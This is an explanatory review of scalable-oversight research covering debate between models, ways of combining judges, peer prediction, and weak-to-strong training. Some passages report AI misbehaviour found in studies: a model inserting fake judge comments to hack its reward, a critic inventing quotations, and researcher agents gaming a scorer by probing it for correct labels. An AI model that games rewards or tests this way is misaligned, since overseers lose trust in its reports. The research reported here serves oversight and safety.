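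Elasky and colleagues offer one explanation of why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their version, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges it. In three of the five model combinations they tried, adding the second model made the judge clearly better at separating right solutions from wrong ones.

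In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising right solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and after it had spoken, the judge treated its opinion as evidence and did much less checking of its own. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before they rely on a debate.

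Where debate helped, it reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more right ones. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one. However, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. The experiment therefore gives little support for the back-and-forth that is central to the theory of debate. In the interview, Irving says this is because current models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a few turns before their accuracy collapses, whereas people can debate for hours.

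### Training models to win debates

A debate that helps a judge before training may stop helping once the models have learned what persuades that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. The researchers chose competition-style mathematics so that they could measure accuracy, but they kept the correct answers out of the training.

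One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both debaters. As Alice, it solved a problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If it sided with Alice six times, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The judge itself never changed. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model without a critic and another with the true answers:

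| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The gain was only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the judge stayed reliable for longer. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and accuracy fell after its peak instead of staying close to it as it did with a critic. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

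The model trained without a critic learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. All of this happened less under debate, although Alice still took unjustified shortcuts. But the debating model trained more slowly, with a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch spent on solving problems, which could explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

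Debate worked this well only because the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, the judge favoured longer ones, and Bob won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

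Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues came closer to that outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, the design was similar and solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so the critic had less to gain from getting better at finding real mistakes. Wells and colleagues also restricted how much the model could reason. Either of these differences, or the word limits, could explain why the results differed.

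The critics in the DeepMind experiment weren't honest either. The researchers told Bob, the critic, to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him only when Alice lost, so he soon stopped conceding and learned to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply then helped, and accuracy was almost the same as with the normal judge and no reply.

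In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Bob improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to recognise correct solutions well when rewarded directly for doing so. A critic that can recognise correct solutions may therefore still have trouble convincing a stubborn or erratic judge. This difficulty would probably be worse on fuzzy tasks, where the critic often can't point to a line of working that is plainly wrong.

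### Allowing for an unknown share of wrong verdicts

Irving has sketched a debate for a judge who is wrong on some fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues against it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

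If the judge is wrong on no more than that fraction, Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers. He can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice wins only with an argument that would hold under any set of errors of that size. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win whenever such an argument exists.

Suppose a claim rests on 100 findings, all equally likely to come up, and ε is 5%. Bob can then overwrite five verdicts. If the claim needs 60 of the findings to be true and 70 are, the claim still holds. If it needs all 100, as a long chain of reasoning would, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one. Like prover-estimator debate, this design rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones.

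Bob couldn't write a rule that covers every question, so the design uses a saved copy of Bob. For each question, someone asks the copy whether to overwrite the answer, then resets the copy so that its decisions don't depend on earlier ones. The organisers can test it on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't overwrite too many answers. However, the copy has to identify in advance which questions will matter. The design's guarantees are also less clear when the debaters have realistic limits on their computing power.

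A bigger problem is which questions ε refers to. Trained models may steer towards unusual questions that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but half of all debates end on a question from that 1%. If Bob may overwrite 1% of the questions on which debates end, he can correct only a fiftieth of the judge's mistakes in debates. If the limit refers to ordinary questions instead, he can use it all on the 1% that the judge gets wrong and so overwrite the verdict in half of all debates, in which case few honest arguments would still win.

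Even a limit based on ordinary questions may give Bob too much power over a single topic. One reader objected that the questions bearing on one claim are a tiny share of those people ask, so Bob could overwrite every verdict that matters to a claim in physics, for example. This problem is especially serious for shared misconceptions, which tend to affect one topic at a time. An allowance large enough to correct everything that physicists in 1880 believed about the aether could also let Bob defeat any true claim about light.

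ε is also hard to measure on questions without known answers, though a larger and better-informed team can sometimes estimate it. Irving also suggests raising ε until debates stop producing useful results, then lowering it a little. This finds the largest error rate that developers can guard against while keeping debates useful, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

### When the smaller questions are disputed too

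The prime-counting debate ends with a question that has a definite answer, but debates about fuzzy tasks may not. In the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, the evidence might include an experiment on another model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and the judge would have to decide how relevant that experiment is to the new system. This is a narrower question than whether the new system is safe, but experts could disagree about it for the same reasons.

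Breaking up the question is still worthwhile if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. How often they do so in safety research is an open question, according to Bowkis and colleagues. A debate could at least show the judge which disputed point the conclusion depends on, although experts can know where they disagree without knowing who is right.

Putting the parts back together causes a separate difficulty. Suppose again that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, that each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the majority disappears if 17 of them are. How likely this is depends on whether the papers tend to be wrong together:

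| How the errors occur | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 0.02% |
| All 66 papers depend on one assumption, which may be false | 10% |
| In groups of 17, just enough to overturn the majority | about 39% |

A judge who examined the papers one at a time would reach the same verdicts in all three cases. The stability condition allows for the worst case, so it guarantees only that the chance of error is below about 40%, which is of little use in a safety assessment. To do better, the judge would have to know how the errors are related.

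Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols, including debate, don't deal with this satisfactorily because they assume that combining the answers is straightforward. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, for example, both sides accept in advance the rule for combining the smaller claims, so Bob can attack a paper but not the decision to count papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that it could help to draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other, as engineers sometimes do when they assess the safety of complex systems. The network would still miss some connections, because reviewers can't include a shared assumption that none of them has noticed.

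### Resolving the disagreement instead

If weak judges struggle to choose between two persuasive opponents, the models could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from human mediation. Two models start with different answers to a question. In each round, they identify the crux, which is the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and reconsider their positions. Each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or reach the maximum number of rounds, and then a weaker model gives the verdict.

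On difficult academic questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% of the time after a debate in which neither model could change its answer. The experiment focused on questions where one of the two models was right, so the judge did no better after that debate than by tossing a coin. Some of the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose official answers contain errors, but those errors affect both procedures.

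The improvement comes largely from replacing the judge's decision with the models' agreement. To see the effect, suppose the two models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in 30%. The judge accepts whatever they agree on and otherwise has to choose:

| Judge's accuracy when the models disagree | After cooperation | After debate |
|---|---|---|
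| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 70% | 71% | 70% |
| 90% | 77% | 90% |

With these invented figures, cooperation helps a weak judge but limits a strong one, because the judge never gets to choose when the models agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call such cases the agreement trap. They prove that cooperation does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is reasonably accurate.

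They also assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and note that a dishonest model could undermine either procedure. Debate was originally meant to make honesty the winning strategy for models that might otherwise mislead people, and cooperation offers no comparable incentive. If developers rewarded models for agreeing, the models might learn to settle on whichever answer was easiest to agree on. Two models that had learned the same misconception would agree from the start. A debate with assigned sides would at least make one of them argue for the other answer.

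## Combining experts who disagree or know only part of the answer

Anyone who asks several experts needs a way to combine their answers into one verdict. Counting votes corrects many individual mistakes, and more elaborate methods give extra weight to judges who seem reliable or piece together what each specialist knows. Most of these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they can fail when the experts share a misconception, just as two models can settle their differences and still agree on a wrong answer.

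### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

The gain shrinks when judges make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

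effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent votes. If they are correlated because all three copy the same source half the time, and the source is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of the time. This is 4.8 percentage points better than a single judge, half the gain from three independent judges.

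*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

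The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the models had been just as accurate individually but had made independent errors, the panel would have scored about 94%. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But finding the best member requires an answer key, so a panel may still be a sensible choice for someone without one.

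Models from different companies still made correlated errors. The two models with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google, and asking all nine models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent ones.

Smaller models gave a similar result when they checked solutions against a reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) formed every possible three-member jury from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

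### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A vote should improve if better judges count for more, but someone first has to find out who the better judges are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was a patient's medical record, which can contain errors that nobody is able to check. In its usual form, the method works like this:

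1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy from how often they gave the provisional answer.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, so that better judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

For example, Anna, Ben and Carla answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They all agree on 45. The other two outvote Anna on 13, Ben on 21 and Carla on 21. Anna therefore sides with the majority on 87 questions, and Ben and Carla on 79 each.

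On a question where Anna disagrees with the other two, her estimated odds of being right are 87 to 13, or 6.7. Ben and Carla each have odds of 79 to 21, or 3.8, which multiply to 14.2 because they agree. Anna's chance of being right is then 6.7 / (6.7 + 14.2) = 32%. In the next round, each of these 13 questions counts as 32% correct for Anna and 68% correct for Ben and Carla, instead of 0% and 100%. The estimates gradually move in Anna's favour:

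| Stage | Anna's accuracy | Ben's and Carla's accuracy | Chance that Anna is right against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| After 1 round | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| After 6 rounds | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 70% | 62% |

By the end, Anna's vote outweighs Ben's and Carla's combined. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes dozens of rounds here. The example assumes that yes and no are equally common and gives each judge a single accuracy. The full model gives each judge a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can represent a doctor who rarely misses a disease but often suspects it in healthy patients.

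The method relies on the assumption that judges' answers are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Suppose instead that Ben and Carla share a misconception that makes them both wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. They are each still right on 70% of the other 80, and Anna is right on 90% of all the questions. Ben's and Carla's true accuracy is 56% each, but the method would estimate it at 79% and Anna's at only 58%. When Anna disagrees with both of them, the method would give her a 9% chance of being right, although she is right in about 86% of those cases.

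This weakness may explain why the method helped Kohli's panel so little. On the main set of questions, it scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple majority's 72.0%. It gained 0.8 points on one of the three other sets and made almost no difference on the other two.

The method also needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 numbers for each judge, because every true rating has its own set of error rates. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five by using the order of the ratings, since a judge who gives a 4 probably thinks more highly of the answer than a judge who gives a 2. Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items for the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both methods hold. But Ahn's method also assumes that judges err independently for an answer of a given quality, so it has the same difficulty with shared misconceptions.

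### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A majority vote can waste knowledge that some of the voters have. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, probably because it is the state's best-known city. The minority who say no are likely to know that the capital is Harrisburg. Giving confident people more weight didn't help, because both groups were about equally confident.

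Their solution is to ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65% of people answer yes and predict that 90% will answer yes, while the other 35% answer no and predict that 70% will answer yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%. Only 65% answer yes, so the winner is no. On a yes-or-no question, the minority answer wins whenever its share of the vote is larger than the average share people predicted for it, in this case 35% against 17%.

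Prelec and colleagues explain why this should lead to the truth by comparing two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes, but in the actual world 60% do. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual vote for yes is therefore lower than predicted, and the method selects the correct answer, no, even though most people said yes. The argument holds only if each answer is more popular in the world where it is true and people have a reasonable idea of how the vote would go in either world.

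Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The experiments also included dermatologists judging photographs of skin lesions and art professionals judging prices.

The art professionals knew that few works sell for more than $30,000, so each of them leaned towards a low price, and a majority vote counted this shared knowledge many times over. The same problem could affect other experts. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

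The rule finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and Prelec and colleagues accept that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. Suppose 98% of physicists in 1880 believed in the aether and, on average, predicted that 95% of their colleagues did. Both an ordinary vote and the surprisingly popular rule would have favored the aether.

The rule can also favour a fringe belief. Suppose 5% of experts hold one and expect 20% of their colleagues to agree, while everyone else expects 1% to hold it. The average prediction is about 2%, so the fringe belief wins with 5% of the vote. The argument about two worlds doesn't apply here, because most experts misjudge how common the belief is.

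### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Researchers can ask a language model to predict other models' answers, or they can estimate how the answers are related. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the surprisingly popular rule using the second approach, estimating from each model's answer how likely the others are to choose each option.

Peer prediction is a related method that rewards an answer for helping someone predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train language models. A small model, the predictor, estimates the probability that model B will give the answer it gave. The predictor then reads model A's answer and estimates the probability again. Model A's score is

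log(probability after reading A's answer) − log(probability before)

If the probability rises from 20% to 40%, A earns 0.69 points. If A's answer misleads the predictor and the probability falls to 10%, A loses 0.69. Each model is scored on how well its answer helps predict every other model's answer, and nobody needs to know the correct answer. The idea is that someone who has solved a difficult problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, while someone who hasn't solved it can't predict the solver's answer.

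To test this, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to answers with low ones. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the predictor was only about a sixtieth of the model's size. Using a much larger model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

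In a separate test, ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for supervising models that know more than their judges, though all the models Qiu and colleagues trained were small by current standards.

They also prove that honesty is a model's best strategy as long as the others are honest. This requires the models to have the same expectations about how answers are related, or the pool of models and predictors to be large and varied enough. The proof doesn't rule out several models coordinating on a false answer, and in the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive.

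Even if the models don't coordinate, peer prediction rewards each one for reporting its beliefs, which may be false. If all the models have learned the same misconception from their training data, a model that states it earns a high score because its answer helps the predictor guess the others' answers.

### Specialists who can only rule out an option

Sometimes no expert knows the whole answer, but each can rule out some possibilities. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments.

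Each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different speciality. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer is in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because they pick the specialist at random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

Let A be the model's accuracy. On the questions with an excluded option, the model is wrong with probability 1 − A, and it has then picked one of K − 1 wrong options. The chance that this is the option the specialist excluded is 1 / (K − 1). A correct model never picks the excluded option, so the rate e at which the model picks it is

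e = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × e

With four options, a model that picks the excluded one 10% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the rate at which the model avoids the excluded one. Here, that is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 70%.

An exclusion contains less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2) / A exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 exclusions for four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

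The experiments show the same pattern. On medical abstracts sorted by disease, the estimated accuracy was 70.4% from full answers, 68.8% from exclusions and 69.7% from both. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 19% from full answers and 11% from exclusions, and the estimate from exclusions had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways of prompting and combining models. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. But the researchers generated all the exclusions from existing answer keys, so the experiments don't show how reliably real specialists can rule options out.

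Specialists' mistakes can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose they wrongly reject the correct option 10% of the time and never wrongly accept an option. With four options, a model that is right 70% of the time would seem to be right only 64% of the time, and a perfect model would score 90%. But if the model shares the specialists' mistake, its estimated accuracy rises. For example, if the cardiologist and the model both fail to recognise an unusual heart attack, the model avoids the correct option that the cardiologist excluded, which raises its score even though its answer is wrong.

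The method also needs a list of options that can be divided neatly among specialists. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For example, when a large program fails, the engineers responsible for each part could say whether the fault is in their part. A research summary is much harder to divide up if it may be misleading in ways nobody has listed.

### Discussion in rounds

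Experts who know different things can also share what they know. In the Delphi method, which the panel of breast pathologists used in a modified form, experts first answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of these answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their answers. They repeat this, often until the answers stop changing much.

When experts first answer separately, an early speaker cannot influence the others, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Written reasons let experts respond to the evidence instead of following the majority.

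The final answers are no longer independent, however. If seven experts are split four to three at first and all agree after three rounds, the unanimous result shouldn't be counted as seven independent votes. Someone may have pointed out a decisive fact, or three people may have got tired of objecting. Keeping the first answers and the reasons for each change helps to distinguish these cases.

### Where to spend experts' time

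Discussion takes a lot of experts' time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two experts who met weekly for six months to label excerpts from tutoring sessions, discuss their disagreements and improve the written labelling instructions. The researchers tested whether disagreement between AI models could show the experts where their time would be most useful.

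Six models labelled 6,595 excerpts using the first draft of the instructions. Experts then labelled some of the excerpts the models disagreed on most and explained their decisions, which a model used to revise the instructions. Models that followed the new instructions matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the instructions that had taken six months. When the experts answered questions about the disagreements instead of labelling examples, the best result was 60.5%.

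The revision took only a few extra hours of the experts' time. But the project treated the labels its own experts had agreed on as correct, so those labels may include mistakes the experts shared.

Errors on which all the models agree are also easy to miss. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong about 251 times. An expert who reviewed every disputed item without making mistakes would correct about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have to read two thirds of the items and would miss the roughly 29 unanimous errors. Checking a random sample of the unanimous answers would help estimate how many errors remain.

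A second model can also help when the first is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have another model read the answer and measure how unlikely the wording is according to that model. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. On some trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty worked as well or better. Neither measure is likely to detect a mistake that both models make with confidence.

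### Disagreement over values

All these methods assume that a question has one correct answer. Two doctors may agree about a frail patient's chances of surviving an operation and how painful the recovery will be, but disagree about whether the operation is worth it. If 60 out of 100 doctors would operate, labeling "operate" as the correct answer presents a majority preference as a medical fact.

Training can exaggerate this. If doctors split 60–40 in favor of operating, the Bradley–Terry formula gives "operate" a lead of 0.41 points, which still reflects their disagreement. But after enough reinforcement learning, the model may recommend the operation almost every time. Dawid and Skene's method could add to the exaggeration by treating the doctors in the minority as less accurate and giving their votes less weight.

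Some test results have the same problem. In Kohli's main set of questions, at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. On many of the others, a model could choose a reasonable reading that thousands of people might share and still be marked wrong. Kohli acknowledges that the majority answer on such items may not be correct. But even on the 179 items with high agreement, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguity doesn't explain their shared errors.

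One proposal is to keep the spread of views instead of reducing it to a single label. If 60 doctors favour an operation and 40 oppose it, developers would record that split and train the model to report it with the reasons on each side. The patient could then decide which reasons matter most. However, some of the 40 may have misread the survival figures, so it helps to ask about the facts separately, correct any mistakes, and only then record how the doctors weigh the operation's benefits against the pain it causes.

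When developers need a single rule, such as whether a model should refuse a certain kind of request, the choice of panel can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of surgeons and 30% of palliative-care doctors would operate. A panel with equal numbers of each would favour the operation by 55% to 45%, but one with twice as many palliative-care doctors as surgeons would oppose it by 53% to 47%.

Another proposal is to choose the panel openly. Developers would publish which groups it includes, how they selected the members and how much weight each vote has. This shows how much the verdict depends on who was asked, though it doesn't make the verdict correct. If developers also publish individual votes, people who object to the panel's make-up can recount them with different weights.

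## Signals that do not need an expert's verdict

Combining experts' answers can't correct a mistake they all share, so developers also look for training signals that don't depend on experts' opinions. They can train a model on questions with known answers and rely on it to do as well on questions without them. They can also test its answers by other means, such as an experiment or a program that checks proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI used a proof checker to confirm about 300 new mathematical results, far more than mathematicians had time to read.

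### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experiment that imitates people supervising a model more capable than they are. A small model takes the place of the people:

1. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers and have it label new questions. It makes many mistakes.
2. They train a strong model on these labels, without showing it which ones are wrong.
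3. They test both models on further questions, along with a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers.

The copy shows how well the strong model could have done with a perfect teacher. The measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (copy's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the copy 80% and the student 75%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

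Burns and colleagues found that strong student models usually did better than the weak teacher models that labeled their training data. This is possible because a strong model has already learned a great deal in earlier training, and the labels mainly specify the task. How much better the student does depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Random mistakes largely average out, so a student with enough labels may avoid them. But if the teacher gets every statistics question wrong, a student that fits the labels perfectly will get them wrong too.

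In a LessWrong post written when the experiment was new, Ansh notes that training might still work if the teacher labels only questions it is confident about, or if the true pattern is easier to learn than the teacher's biases. Neither is likely to help with a misconception that experts hold confidently and apply consistently. Ansh also recommends combining this kind of training with scalable oversight. For example, a person could read a model's critiques of two answers before choosing between them, and developers could train only on the choices the person was sure about.

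### Looking for answers that fit together

In a 2025 method that needs no teacher, researchers start with a model's guesses at the labels for a set of questions. They then change the labels step by step, looking for a combination in which the model can easily predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. For example, if three solutions to the same maths problem reach three different answers, at most one can be right, so labels that mark two as correct must contain a mistake.

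This works only if the truth is the most coherent pattern the model can find. Physicists' beliefs about light in 1880 fitted together well, and a model trained on their writings would probably find the false claim that the aether exists easy to predict from their other beliefs.

### What AI agents found

AI agents have made progress on finding better ways to learn from weak labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. A student model with 4 billion parameters had to learn from a teacher with half a billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot replies was better.

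Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap at best. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the copy 80%, as in the earlier example, the researchers' best student would score 64.6% and the agents' best 79.4%.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, relies heavily on consistency. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders. A student that gives a reply an 80% chance of being better when it comes first should also give it 80% when it comes second. Without using any labels, the method adjusts the student to make its predictions confident and consistent across the two orders.

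The method also searches inside the student for a signal that separates better replies from worse ones. Consistency can't establish which direction of the signal means "better", because reversing every answer leaves the answers just as consistent. The method therefore picks the direction that agrees with the weak teacher more often. If the teacher were wrong most of the time, the method would pick the wrong direction.

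The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to cheat. An agent could find the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score rose. On programming questions, agents ran the programs instead of learning from the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

The 0.97 may therefore partly reflect repeated attempts at the same test. Results on other tasks are better evidence, but they were mixed. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance.

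The agents made progress because a program with the correct answers scored every attempt. A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, kept to problems of this kind. Its agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, and the best methods reduced them significantly. In the full report, Anthropic (2026) explains that public tests can measure many such failures, whereas research on scalable oversight is hard to supervise. It also acknowledges that these tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

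### Whether what a model learns carries over

In easy-to-hard training, developers train a model on easy problems with reliable answers and hope that it will also solve harder ones. They can test this wherever they know the answers to some hard problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did so in programming, training agents on easy and medium questions and testing them partly on harder ones. Some of the agents' shortcuts also worked on the harder test, so a good result doesn't prove that a model has learned what its developers intended.

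Ansh thinks models may transfer skills more easily between subjects of similar difficulty than from easy questions to hard ones. Designing secure cryptography could be as hard as making AI safe, but people have worked on it for longer and can judge the results better. Developers could train a model on hard cryptography problems and then use it for safety research. This is more plausible for technical problems than for moral ones, and Ansh accepts that cryptography may be poor preparation for population ethics, which concerns how to value the existence of different numbers of people.

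A more optimistic view is that training on a wider range of checkable tasks will make models good at everything else. One piece of evidence is that models already write well, although no program can reliably score writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly well, so models have had a good training signal for it. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence that models will do well on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

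They give an example of how transfer could fail unnoticed. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They can't score such designs reliably, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure something other than honesty, the model will get better at predicting that instead. To find out whether its new experiments are any good, the developers would have to judge them, which they can't do reliably.

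Researchers might learn enough about how models generalise to predict when a skill will transfer, and then they would not need to check the final task. They don't yet have a theory reliable enough for this.

Developers could also check a small sample thoroughly. A large team with AI assistants might spend a month judging 50 answers, which is far too slow for training but could show whether the training had worked. This is one way to combine generalisation with scalable oversight. However, if the team shares a misconception that the model has learned, it will wrongly conclude that the training worked.

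Researchers can also test the model on similar questions whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the model's training data ends, so that researchers have the results but the model hasn't seen them. Ansh points out that such tests can use the actual model that developers plan to deploy, although a model trying to deceive them might recognise the checkable questions and behave well only on those.

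Even if a model is honest, a training method that works where researchers can check the answers may not work where they can't. Suppose the method has worked in all 20 subjects where researchers could check it. This would be good evidence that it works in another subject chosen at random from the same group. But a subject where nobody can check the answers is outside that group, and the reason nobody can check them may also cause the method to fail.

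### Experiments and forecasts

Scientists have often settled questions that no expert could answer beforehand. One argument in AI safety is that developers should study how they did this and look for equivalents in training:

| How science makes progress | Equivalent in training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and practical results | Reward answers that turn out to be right | Some questions never produce a clear result |
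| Peer review | Reward answers that a judge prefers | Researchers learn to please reviewers |
| Long work in good faith, openly shared | Let a model think for a long time, then train it on what it finds | It relies on the model's good faith |
| Markets and bets | Train a model to forecast, then reward ideas that change its forecasts | A persuasive falsehood can also change a forecast |

The argument's proponent is most sceptical of peer review, the closest equivalent to training on expert approval. In several fields, researchers learned to produce interesting results that later failed to replicate. In the discussion, people with research experience added that the system depends heavily on scientists who are honest to begin with.

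An experiment can correct a mistake that every expert makes. For example, rewarding a model for correctly predicting the Michelson–Morley measurement of 1887 would have favored predictions that departed from physicists' shared belief in the aether.

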